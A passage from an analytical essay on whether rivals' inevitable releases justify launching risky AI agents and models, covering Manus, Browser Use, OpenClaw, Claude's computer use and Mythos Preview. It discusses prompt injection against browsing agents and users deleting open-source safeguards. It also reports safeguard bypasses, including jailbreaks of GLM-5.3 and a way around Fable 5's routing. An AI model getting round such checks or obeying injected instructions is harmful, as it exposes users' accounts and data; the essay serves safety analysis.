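Manus soon became less dependent on Anthropic. RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang* (2025) lists both Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among Manus's models. In July 2025, Zhang told a Silicon Valley audience that Manus used only Anthropic's and Google's models, according to a Data Phoenix transcript.

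By October 2025 Manus was also using OpenAI's models, Ji said in a webinar (yuntaozhang999, *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*). He preferred Claude for coding, Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for mathematics and complex reasoning. His team re-evaluated its choices every month or two and had designed Manus to make switching models easy.

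Manus had stopped using open-source models by then, which Ji attributed to cost. An agent has to process a long history of its own actions before each step, and the large providers are better at storing the results of that processing for reuse. So Qwen could not easily have replaced Claude, even though Butterfly Effect already had its own versions of Qwen.

This later history only partly supports the reply. In October 2025, Ji still considered Claude the best choice for agents, so the other models had become usable but not necessarily as good. Anthropic might have delayed a good version of Manus by a few months if it had refused to supply the company at launch, but a delay of a year seems unlikely, given how quickly Google's and OpenAI's models improved.

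The defence that someone else would have done it is stronger for selling a model than for launching a product. If Anthropic refuses to sell to Manus and Google gets the contract, Google takes Anthropic's place, as another chemist takes the job that George turns down, so MacAskill's subtraction applies fairly directly. If Claude resists prompt injection better than the model that would replace it, Anthropic makes Manus safer by selling to it. In March 2025, however, Manus without Claude would probably have launched later or been weaker, and a weaker agent that gave up after three steps couldn't have done much damage.

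### Safeguards and safety documents

Manus gave each task its own machine in the cloud, so a mistake was unlikely to damage the user's computer. Zhang chose this design more to improve the product than to prevent such damage. A user could close the laptop while Manus kept working, and Manus didn't need to ask permission before each action, whereas an agent on the user's own machine might have to. But a separate machine doesn't protect an email account that the user has logged in to through Manus's browser.

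Ji described several other protections in the October 2025 webinar. Manus checked traffic leaving the virtual machine, so that an injected instruction couldn't easily send out confidential information. It required the user to confirm or take over before sensitive operations. Users could also choose whether Manus stayed logged in to a website.

He was less reassuring about malicious web pages, saying that prompt injection through a page was "somehow out of scope" for a company that builds applications. He said Manus was working closely with Anthropic and Google, which were adding guardrails to their models, and he hoped Manus could ask users to take over less often as those guardrails improved. But Anthropic relied on developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data, so a user who let Manus stay logged in was exposed if both Anthropic's and Manus's protections fell short.

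Users didn't supervise Manus much either. The company had put a lot of engineering work into letting people interrupt a task, but Zhang said very few did. He described giving Manus a task, putting his phone back in his pocket and never watching the work.

Some people were worried by how easily Jian got the sandbox code. ChinaTalk's *Manus* said it hinted at wider security problems. Ji replied that the code was only lightly disguised and did nothing except receive commands from the agents. If he was right, the leak was embarrassing but didn't show that an attacker could reach users' data.

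Manus published no detailed technical paper with its release, according to Fortune. Ji's account of its protections came seven months after the launch and, unlike OpenAI's system card for Operator, included no failure rates.

This kind of silence was common. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index disclosed no internal safety results. Only one of the five Chinese agents in the index had a published safety framework or compliance standard. The article also quotes a criticism that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it. Ji's remarks about web pages illustrate that division fairly clearly, though he did at least explain what Manus had added.

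### Ownership and Anthropic's restriction on Chinese-controlled companies

In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. The US Treasury reviewed the deal under new rules on investment in Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules didn't apply, partly because Manus relied on foundation models from companies such as Anthropic rather than training its own.

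Anthropic already refused to offer Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies under Chinese control wherever they operated, including any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it didn't serve. It said Chinese law could force such companies to share data, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or train competing models. These reasons concerned national security and had little to do with how safely a customer's agent behaved.

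The rule evidently didn't stop Manus at first, since Ji was still recommending Claude a month later. But it shows that Anthropic could turn away a whole class of customers when it thought the risk was high enough, even though they could buy from someone else.

Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus resumed independent operations under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In July, the Chinese technology company Tencent was negotiating to take the largest stake in Manus, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026).

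On 8 October 2026 Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The private equity firm Boyu Capital led the round, Tencent took part, and the reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). If Chinese companies now own more than half of Manus, Anthropic's rule would bar it from using Claude. It is unclear whether they do, or whether Manus still runs on Claude.

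Manus had released version 2.0 a few days earlier. According to Deutscher, a new feature called Cue can give an agent its own email account and digital wallet. In Zhang's 2025 talk, Manus still couldn't complete a purchase by itself.

### Manus and the four checks

There is no sign that Butterfly Effect was building Manus long before the first launch. Zhang dated the start of the project to October 2024, the same month as Anthropic's beta. He said the idea came from watching people who couldn't program use Cursor, an AI coding tool. They accepted all the code without reading it and looked only at the result, so the founders decided to build a product that showed only the result. Anthropic's beta therefore probably didn't inspire Manus, though it may have encouraged the team once work had begun.

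The first launch probably didn't speed Manus up much either. Zhang told his Silicon Valley audience that a start-up's only lasting advantage is working fast, so his team would have been in a hurry anyway. Access to Claude much more plausibly explains how the team could finish in five months.

Manus's safeguards are closer to Operator's than to those in Anthropic's beta, because Manus and Operator both ask the user to confirm an action or take over. As with Mariner's confirmations, the resemblance is only weak evidence of copying, and it is no evidence that Anthropic's example had any effect.

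Manus differs sharply from Mariner and Operator on the fourth check, because Anthropic supplied the model that made it work, and there was probably no equally good substitute at the time. Manus also could not have been much of a reason for Anthropic to launch in October 2024, when the Manus project had barely begun.

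## Open-source browser agents and OpenClaw: the rivals no launch could hold back

Manus controlled its browser partly with Browser Use, an open-source package. Open-source projects like this are the best evidence that computer-use agents were coming whatever Anthropic did, because several existed before October 2024.

### What was available before the first launch

Hobbyists built browser agents early. In *The Self-Operating Computer Framework*, Bickett (2025) recalls a mid-2021 demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-3 browsed the web and bought a pair of AirPods. In September 2022 another programmer published Natbot, a browser agent that took a weekend to write.

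In November 2023 Bickett, who worked for the start-up HyperWrite, connected OpenAI's new model, GPT-4 with vision, to a program that could move the mouse. The program laid a grid over a screenshot, the model guessed how far across and down to click, and the program converted the guess into pixels. Bickett asked for a poem in a new note, and the model clicked on the window and typed one. Within weeks the code was online and had become the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The program used much the same loop as Anthropic's beta, which came about eleven months later.

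*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a browser agent on 643 tasks across 15 real websites, the benchmark on which Google later scored Mariner. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo with vision and completed 59.1% of the tasks. Agent-E, a July 2024 agent that read only the text of each page, reached 73.1%, according to a later comparison in *WebSight* (2025).

These scores make the agents look more useful than they were. The tests by He and colleagues left out websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), and an agent can do the most damage where the user is logged in. Agent-E's performance was also very uneven. *Agent-E* (2024) reports a 27.3% success rate on the travel site Booking, and in nearly all of the failures the agent didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. GPT-4o completed only 19.78% of the tasks in *VisualWebArena* (2024), which depend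 more on understanding images.

Desktop software was harder still. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced its benchmark in April 2024, when the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks. That model had the help of the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, menus and other items on the screen and their positions. On 10 October, twelve days before the first launch, *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported 20.58% on the same benchmark and published its code. The agent searches the web for advice on a task, consults notes on its earlier attempts, divides the task into parts and takes one action at a time.

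| System | Date | What the model received | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | April 2024 | Screenshots | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2024 | Accessibility tree | 12.2% |
| Agent S with GPT-4o | October 2024 | Both | 20.6% |
| Claude's computer-use beta | October 2024 | Screenshots | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |

Agent S had an easier job than Claude because the accessibility tree gave it positions that Claude had to find in the image. Some software doesn't provide a good tree. But someone who only wanted the task done could get roughly the same success rate from the free agent. Agent S did almost as well (20.48%) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version Anthropic had been selling since June.

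The claim that rivals would ship regardless was already true of free agents in October 2024. These agents also resembled Anthropic's beta more closely than Operator did, because both were for programmers who supplied their own computers. In the simple model, T is therefore zero, so the cautious product is never alone on the market. If the other invented numbers stay the same and the launch doesn't affect rivals, launching cuts total harm from 240 units to about 211.

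That calculation assumes that free agents already had the whole market, but few non-programmers could have set one up. It also assumes that a safer product would draw users away from the free agents.

The agents were free, but most of the models they relied on were not. Xie and colleagues also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these, Mixtral, completed 2.98% of the tasks, and Meta's Llama 3 completed 1.61%. A capable agent needed a model from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the leading developers were themselves helping to supply the agents that were supposedly coming anyway. They would have found it hard to stop doing so, though, because a request to choose the next click looks much like any other question about a picture or a web page.

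### How Browser Use works

*browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026) dates the package's first release to 6 November 2024, 15 days after the first launch. Its creators, Gregor Zunic and Magnus Müller, had both studied data science at ETH Zurich, according to Y Combinator's *Browser Use*. They said on Hacker News that they had built it in five days. They acknowledged that people had made similar tools before, and said they wanted to save others from writing the hard part again.

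Müller, posting as MagMueller, in *Launch HN*, later explained the basic method. Applied to a restaurant booking, it goes like this:

1. Browser Use goes through the web page and makes a numbered list of everything a visitor could click or fill in, for example a button (1), a drop-down menu (2) and a text box (3).
2. It sends the list to a model along with the user's task, and can add a screenshot.
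3. The model replies with an action, such as typing "Friday" into item 3.
4. Playwright, a free library for controlling browsers, carries out the action, and Browser Use reads the page again.

Ordinary models were good enough because they picked a number from a list instead of measuring pixels. Browser Use worked with any model supported by LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models. The example on Browser Use's early download page used an OpenAI model. In the current version, the model writes short Python programs to operate the browser, which gives it more freedom.

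Browser Use grew fast, helped by other companies' launches. After OpenAI released Operator, users kept asking for a version of Browser Use they didn't have to run themselves, and the project shipped one four days later. By then it had 25,000 GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects they like. The hosted service cost $30 a month, much less than the plan Operator required. In March 2025, after a post about how Manus used the package, daily downloads rose from about 5,000 to 28,000 in a week, according to TechCrunch's *Browser Use, one of the tools powering Manus, is also going viral*.

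The hosted version is a clear example of acceleration, explained by the people who made the decision, but it was prompted by OpenAI's launch rather than Anthropic's beta. The beta might have accelerated the original package too, since the founders started work in the weeks after the beta appeared. But they don't credit it in either of their Hacker News launch posts, and they had already been writing programs to automate websites for about ten years.

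### A free model trained to use a screen

Browser Use still needed a model built by someone else. In January 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released UI-TARS, an open-weight model trained to operate software. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 50 billion more tokens (fragments of text or images). The training data included labelled screenshots, recorded sequences of actions, and reasoning based on six million tutorials. The team then had the model attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual machines and trained it further on the better attempts. They also trained it on pairs of mistakes and corrections.

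Like Claude in the October beta, UI-TARS works only from screenshots. It scored 22.7% on OSWorld with 15 steps and 24.6% with 50. About three months after the first launch, anyone with powerful enough hardware could run a model that beat Claude on Anthropic's own headline test. OpenAI's agent did much better that same month, but no company can cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

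Anthropic's release had some influence on UI-TARS, at least by giving it a score to beat. Qin and colleagues also cite Anthropic's model as one of several recent models trained to operate screens, alongside academic ones such as ShowUI and OS-Atlas. The project had probably begun before October 2024, because ByteDance would have had to work extremely fast to collect and filter so much data in three months.

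Some smaller projects used the first launch directly. In the discussion under the post by Gregor and Magnus, the developer of Cerebellum, a free browser agent, said that an older version had read simplified page code with GPT-4o and Gemini. The developer had found that Claude performed about as well from screenshots alone, and had switched to it. Another developer had built a Chrome extension that ran Claude's computer use and was waiting for Google to approve it. The beta gave both developers a useful new component, though Browser Use shows that they could have built an agent without it.

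### Safeguards that anyone can delete

The AI Agent Index's entry on Browser Use found no guardrails, no actions that required the user's approval and no published safety tests. The developers recommended running the agent in a sandbox but didn't require it. They also advertised that it could get past CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. Users could pause or stop the agent at any time.

The latest version offers more protection. It normally runs in a browser on the company's servers, so many mistakes don't affect the user's own machine. Users can also restrict the agent to certain websites, but Zunic calls this "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox", because Python code the model writes can still contact other sites. After each run, another request to the model checks for signs of prompt injection. This may help the user clean up, but the agent may already have acted on the injected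 instructions, for example by sending an email. Business customers can ask about an option that requires a person to approve sensitive steps.

Some early users worried about security. A developer of a competing product argued in the *Launch HN* discussion that if people connected Browser Use to their everyday Chrome browser in debugging mode, a malicious website could take over the computer. Zunic replied that browsers in production run inside containers. That was a fair answer for the hosted service, but it didn't help people who had followed the instructions for connecting their own browser.

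Others wanted less protection. One reader of the founders' first post had been excited about Claude's computer use until videos showed it running only in a container, one of the main precautions in Anthropic's demonstration program. The reader wanted to automate Windows programs with real files, so the container was a reason to look for another tool. Somebody pointed out that Browser Use needed no container.

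Open-source licensing limits how much good a cautious developer's example can do. Browser Use has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code with no safety conditions. Suppose its developers, Müller and Zunic, had copied Operator's confirmation step in February 2025. A user who found the questions annoying could have deleted the step and shared the altered version. Operator's users couldn't do that, because OpenAI ran the program. A good example can still improve an open-source project's default settings, which many people never change, but users who want to remove those defaults still can.

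Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove. Someone who runs Browser Use on Claude also gets Claude's training to resist planted instructions and any tendency it has to avoid making purchases. Anthropic therefore probably has more influence over open-source agents through the models it sells than through the example of its own products. But that influence ends if the user switches to a model such as UI-TARS.

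### OpenClaw and its three names

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became famous within weeks in early 2026. Binns (2026) explained in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that a single developer, Peter Steinberger, built it and that people install it on their own machines. It began as a way to message a model through WhatsApp and have it carry out tasks on a home computer, according to the newsletter writer catalaize in *OpenClaw*.

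Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, a play on Claude, which did most of the reasoning in the early version. Anthropic objected to the name on 27 January, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. TechCrunch's *OpenClaw's AI assistants are now building their own social network* reported that Anthropic didn't prompt the second change, but that this time Steinberger got help with trademark research and asked OpenAI for permission to be safe.

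If the newsletter is right about the early version, Anthropic again supplied the model behind a rival agent, as it had with Manus. Anthropic noticed OpenClaw soon enough to defend its trademark. It could also have asked then for safeguards, such as a confirmation before the agent deletes files or sends messages, but it is unclear whether it did. Refusing to supply Claude might not have helped for long, because OpenClaw soon stopped relying on a single company's models.

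OpenClaw inspired a family of similar tools, which users call "claws". In March the chipmaker Nvidia released NemoClaw, which makes OpenClaw easier to set up and adds security controls, according to VentureBeat. Adding controls to a risky agent is a more direct way to make it safer than releasing a separate product and hoping that others copy it, though anyone who doesn't want the controls can still install plain OpenClaw.

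### Claude on users' own Macs

On 23 March 2026 Anthropic released computer use to consumers as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers. Claude could now operate the user's own Mac from Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Cowork, a tool for general office work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) noted that the feature worked with Dispatch, a new tool for giving Claude tasks from a phone. OpenClaw had started with much the same idea. Windows users got the feature on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026).

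Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) presented screen control as a fallback for tasks where Claude lacks the tools it needs. VentureBeat connected the release to OpenClaw, writing that Anthropic's timing was "not accidental" and that the company was entering a market the open-source community had essentially created. The article quotes nobody at Anthropic on why the feature came out in March.

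VentureBeat's guess is plausible. OpenClaw had just shown that many people would let an agent act freely on their own computers, and a company selling a similar service would want to respond. But Anthropic had been exploring a consumer version since 2024 and already had an agent for Chrome. Its models had also become much better at using computers, most recently with Sonnet 4.6 in February. OpenClaw may well have brought the release forward, but Anthropic would probably have put Claude on people's desktops soon even without it.

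Anthropic attached a fair number of protections:

- Claude first tries a direct connection to a service such as Gmail, then the Chrome browser, and controls the screen only as a last resort.
- It asks for permission before it uses each application.
- Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, and users can block others.
- The system scans for signs of prompt injection.
- Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces, but says these limits "aren't absolute".
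- The user can stop Claude at any point.

Anthropic warns users that there is no sandbox between Claude and their applications. It advises against using the feature for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or apps that hold other people's personal data. Cowork normally asks before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic warns that computer use lacks the permission checks on Cowork's other tools, so Claude might delete a file by clicking without asking first. Business customers' audit logs also didn't record what Claude did in Cowork.

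The 2026 product does not use the separate virtual machine that Anthropic recommended in 2024. Anthropic also promoted it as working "while you're away", although it had warned beta users not to leave the agent unattended. John Voorhees of MacStories, who tested Dispatch on the first day, found that about half his requests worked and thought it wasn't reliable enough to use away from his desk.

Better models and monitoring may justify some of this change. An agent on an empty virtual machine is also of little use to someone who wants help with their own files, as the reader on Hacker News complained in 2024. But if OpenClaw affected the decision, a less guarded product helped shape what the cautious developer released, whereas the "anyway" argument relies on the cautious developer influencing less guarded products.

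Anthropic could reply that it gave people a safer alternative to OpenClaw. VentureBeat quotes one user who was pleased for non-technical people who didn't want to set up OpenClaw or didn't know how. Some of those people might otherwise have managed to install OpenClaw and had fewer protections. Others would have had no such agent, and for them Anthropic's product adds risk without replacing a riskier agent.

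### How the free agents do on the four checks

| | Was it under way before October 2024? | Did the first launch speed it up? | Did it copy Anthropic's safeguards? | Did it depend on Anthropic's models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | No, but similar agents existed | Possibly, by drawing attention to the idea | No sign of it | No, it works with many models |
| UI-TARS | Probably | Perhaps a little, as a score to beat | Unclear | No, ByteDance built it on Qwen |
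| OpenClaw | No sign of it | Unlikely, over a year later | No sign of it | At first, according to catalaize |

These projects strongly support the claim that somebody would release computer-use agents regardless. WebVoyager, Agent-E and Agent S all came before the first launch, and the founders of Browser Use built theirs in only five days. But the projects give almost no support to the claim that a careful example makes rivals safer. A hobbyist has less to lose from a careless release than a large company, which has a reputation to protect and employees who may object, as some at OpenAI did. Anyone can also undo whatever precautions the hobbyist takes.

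The argument that competitors will release computer-use agents anyway fits Anthropic's decision in March 2026 better than its decision in October 2024. By March 2026, OpenClaw was already in wide use, so Anthropic couldn't have hastened OpenClaw's release, and existing users might move to something safer. But Anthropic was then following a riskier product, and the argument for doing that doesn't require anyone to go first.

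## Two cases of holding back: Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026

If rivals will release a risky product anyway, a developer that waits should lose customers to them and achieve little. Anthropic has tested this prediction twice, by holding back the first version of Claude in 2022 and by keeping its most capable models from the general public for about four months in 2026.

### The chatbot of 2022

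Anthropic had roughly 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that Dario Amodei knew releasing the chatbot could make the company rich and famous, but decided to keep testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, on 30 November, and set off a rush of investment in AI. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, as NDTV reported.

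Amodei's reason was almost the reverse of the "anyway" argument. On a podcast in February 2026, he said he had feared that releasing Claude would start an "arms race" that might pressure competitors to ship powerful models without adequate safeguards, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). In the simple model, this means he expected the acceleration, d, to be large.

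The race began anyway, and holding Claude back probably delayed it by about three months at most. Even that delay assumes Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, which a start-up of 50 people might not have managed. Word of an unreleased product can also get out. If people at OpenAI heard how good Claude was, they may have felt some pressure to hurry even without a launch.

Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei has called it "very commercially expensive". But many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money, and so found Amodei more credible than other executives when he warned of catastrophic risks. Regulators, however, started listening to such warnings because of a competitor's release, ChatGPT.

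The simple model gives a rough idea of how close the choice was. With T at three months and the other invented numbers unchanged, going first leads to 202.8 units of harm if it doesn't affect rivals. Joining the market three and a half months after the rival, as Anthropic did, leads to 189 units if the latecomer still wins 30% of users. If arriving late cuts its share to 10%, the total is 203, about the same as going first. If going first sped up rivals at all, waiting would be the better choice.

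In 2024, Amodei told Perrigo he suspected that holding Claude back in 2022 was the right thing to do, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. He thought the market similarly rewarded companies for taking risks and punished them for being responsible. He tried to change those incentives, partly through the Responsible Scaling Policy.

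By October 2024 the AI race was well under way, so the fear of starting one, which had stopped Anthropic from releasing Claude in 2022, was a weaker reason to hold back computer use. But releasing it could still speed the race up.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's next well-known delay was over a more specific danger. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, turned out to be very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for security work.

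*Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's comparison of Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data.

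In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026. On 7 April the company announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic called the effort Project Glasswing and put up $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

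Anthropic explained the decision by saying that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers who weren't committed to using them safely. That is the first premise of the "anyway" argument, but Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion. Because others would soon have similar models, it wanted defenders to have one first. It chose to work with a small group, the option it had left out when it explained the computer-use beta.

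On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Anthropic routes Fable 5 requests about hacking, and some about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8, which isn't capable enough to complete the most dangerous ones. Anthropic admitted that this would also divert some harmless requests. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

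On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone to comply. It believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without it. This was a small "anyway" argument, and it was unusually easy to check because the other models were already on sale. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access.

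### What rivals released in the meantime

OpenAI caught up quickly with GPT-5.5, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested and found comparable to Mythos Preview at security work. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, that GPT-5.5 was generally available and Mythos wasn't.

On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, though ten attempts are too few to make much of that difference. AISI also reported that the newer version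 solved a second simulation that no model had solved before.

OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made three weeks earlier. It could have moved the release date, but there's no sign that it did.

Google doesn't seem to have matched Mythos at security work that spring. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 0.2 points behind on graduate-level science questions, but when AISI described the jump in hacking ability in April, it named only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. As a Glasswing partner, Google could use its competitor's model on its own software.

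Developers of open-weight models took longer, and their releases matter more for security because users can remove the safeguards.

| Open-weight model | Month in 2026 | How it compared with the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | About 8 months behind in overall ability |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 4 to 7 months behind at hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July | Never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks, where the best closed models averaged 20 successes |
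| GLM-5.3 | August | Level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%) |

The DeepSeek estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and the GLM-5.2 estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together. The last row is based on tests by Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

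GLM-5.3 was closer to the original Mythos Preview than to Mythos 5. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built 50 exploits in one set of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and at least six months after Anthropic first had such models. So the gap did get filled, first by a company with safeguards and then by one with much weaker safeguards.

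### Whether rivals copied the restrictions

OpenAI also gives vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners unrestricted access to its models for security work, while other customers get a limited version. Axios called this similar to Anthropic's arrangement but didn't report that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic. Any company with a model that can break into computers would probably think of vetting its customers. OpenAI didn't copy the most costly part of Anthropic's approach, since it put GPT-5.5 on general sale while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back.

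Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks so that vetted security partners could test the model. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

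Anthropic's example plausibly had some influence, because Z.ai compared its model with Mythos 5 and must have known how Anthropic had released it. But *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that intelligence officials from the United States and four allies had also warned in June that AI was only months away from making cyberattacks much worse. Z.ai could have become more careful because of this warning, or to reassure governments that were debating whether to restrict open models.

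The precautions didn't achieve much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making a competitor look careless. Still, a two-week delay before an irreversible release is a much smaller step than Anthropic's continuing limits on Mythos.

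### What defenders did with the time

By early June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some repairs began before the project was announced. Willison traced the OpenBSD fix to 25 March, about two weeks earlier, so defenders had already benefited from part of the time since February.

However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. The people who had to fix them were already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, described a "tsunami" of security reports, many of them very good, that took up hours of his day. For volunteers like him, a longer head start may be less useful than money or help with repairs.

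Some of these flaws would have been found without Glasswing, especially once GPT-5.5 was on sale. But defenders would have had to pay for the work themselves, and attackers could have started looking for the flaws at the same time.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. The head start had ended more than a month earlier, when Z.ai released the model's weights. Lambert took the lack of reported attacks as a reason not to ban open models. It could mean that the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought, or that defenders had used their time well. But it's weak evidence for either, because attackers rarely announce which model they used and may need more than a month to plan a serious attack.

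### Restraint as publicity

Publicly calling a product too dangerous to sell is also a good way to advertise it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, said Anthropic's caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt". It noted that OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear of spam and disinformation, and that the public later enthusiastically welcomed much stronger models. It also said that a company whose model outperforms its competitors' has little to lose by generating publicity while it prepares to sell the product.

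The AI researcher Bau (2026) also thought that holding back GPT-2 "felt like theater", because OpenAI had nothing at stake, but he saw Mythos differently. The evidence of danger was better this time, because a government institute had measured the model's abilities and outsiders like Willison could look up the repairs. Willison agreed that such announcements attract publicity, but he expected Anthropic's caution to prove warranted.

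Publicity alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. By 30 April customers could buy a comparable model from OpenAI, so Anthropic had lost the comfortable lead that let it wait with little disadvantage. It still waited another 40 days. Amodei later wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending his wider strategy against a critic, so he had reason to emphasize the sacrifice.

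In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the decisions Amodei cited, including this one, had been expensive. He added that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, some of them not obvious to the public. Anthropic probably had mixed motives, but that doesn't change how many flaws its partners fixed.

The publicity could also have done harm, though, by showing competitors what was possible. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly on tasks that rewarded it for finding security flaws, then advertised scores close to those of Mythos 5. Z.ai might have done this without Anthropic's announcement, since models that improve at coding tend to improve at hacking too. A quieter project would have shown competitors less, but 50 organisations could hardly have fixed thousands of flaws without anyone noticing.

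### Why waiting could do more for Mythos than for computer use

T, measured against Anthropic's nearest competitor, was roughly three months in 2026, as it was in the earlier cases. GPT-5.5 was on sale within three months of February. ChatGPT came out about three months after Anthropic finished the first Claude, and Operator came out 93 days after the computer-use beta.

Anthropic's computer-use beta and Mythos differed in Anthropic's lead over developers with few or no safeguards. Free computer-use agents were available before the beta, so by that measure T was zero in October 2024. For Mythos, it was at least six months.

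The extra time was useful because people could repair the software that Mythos put at risk. The simple model omits these repairs because it assumes that a rival's product does the same harm per month whenever it arrives. If defenders instead fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws each month (an invented rate), they would have fixed about 8% between the announcement of Mythos Preview and 30 April, and about 40% by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3. On these assumptions, a delay reduces harm even though rivals are certain to catch up, and it reduces harm more the longer they take.

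Defenders could have done much less with three more months without computer use, because website owners can't fix prompt injection in advance as they could a list of flaws. Developers could have used the time to add confirmations and monitors, as OpenAI did while it delayed Operator, but each developer can do that for its own product without asking the others to wait.

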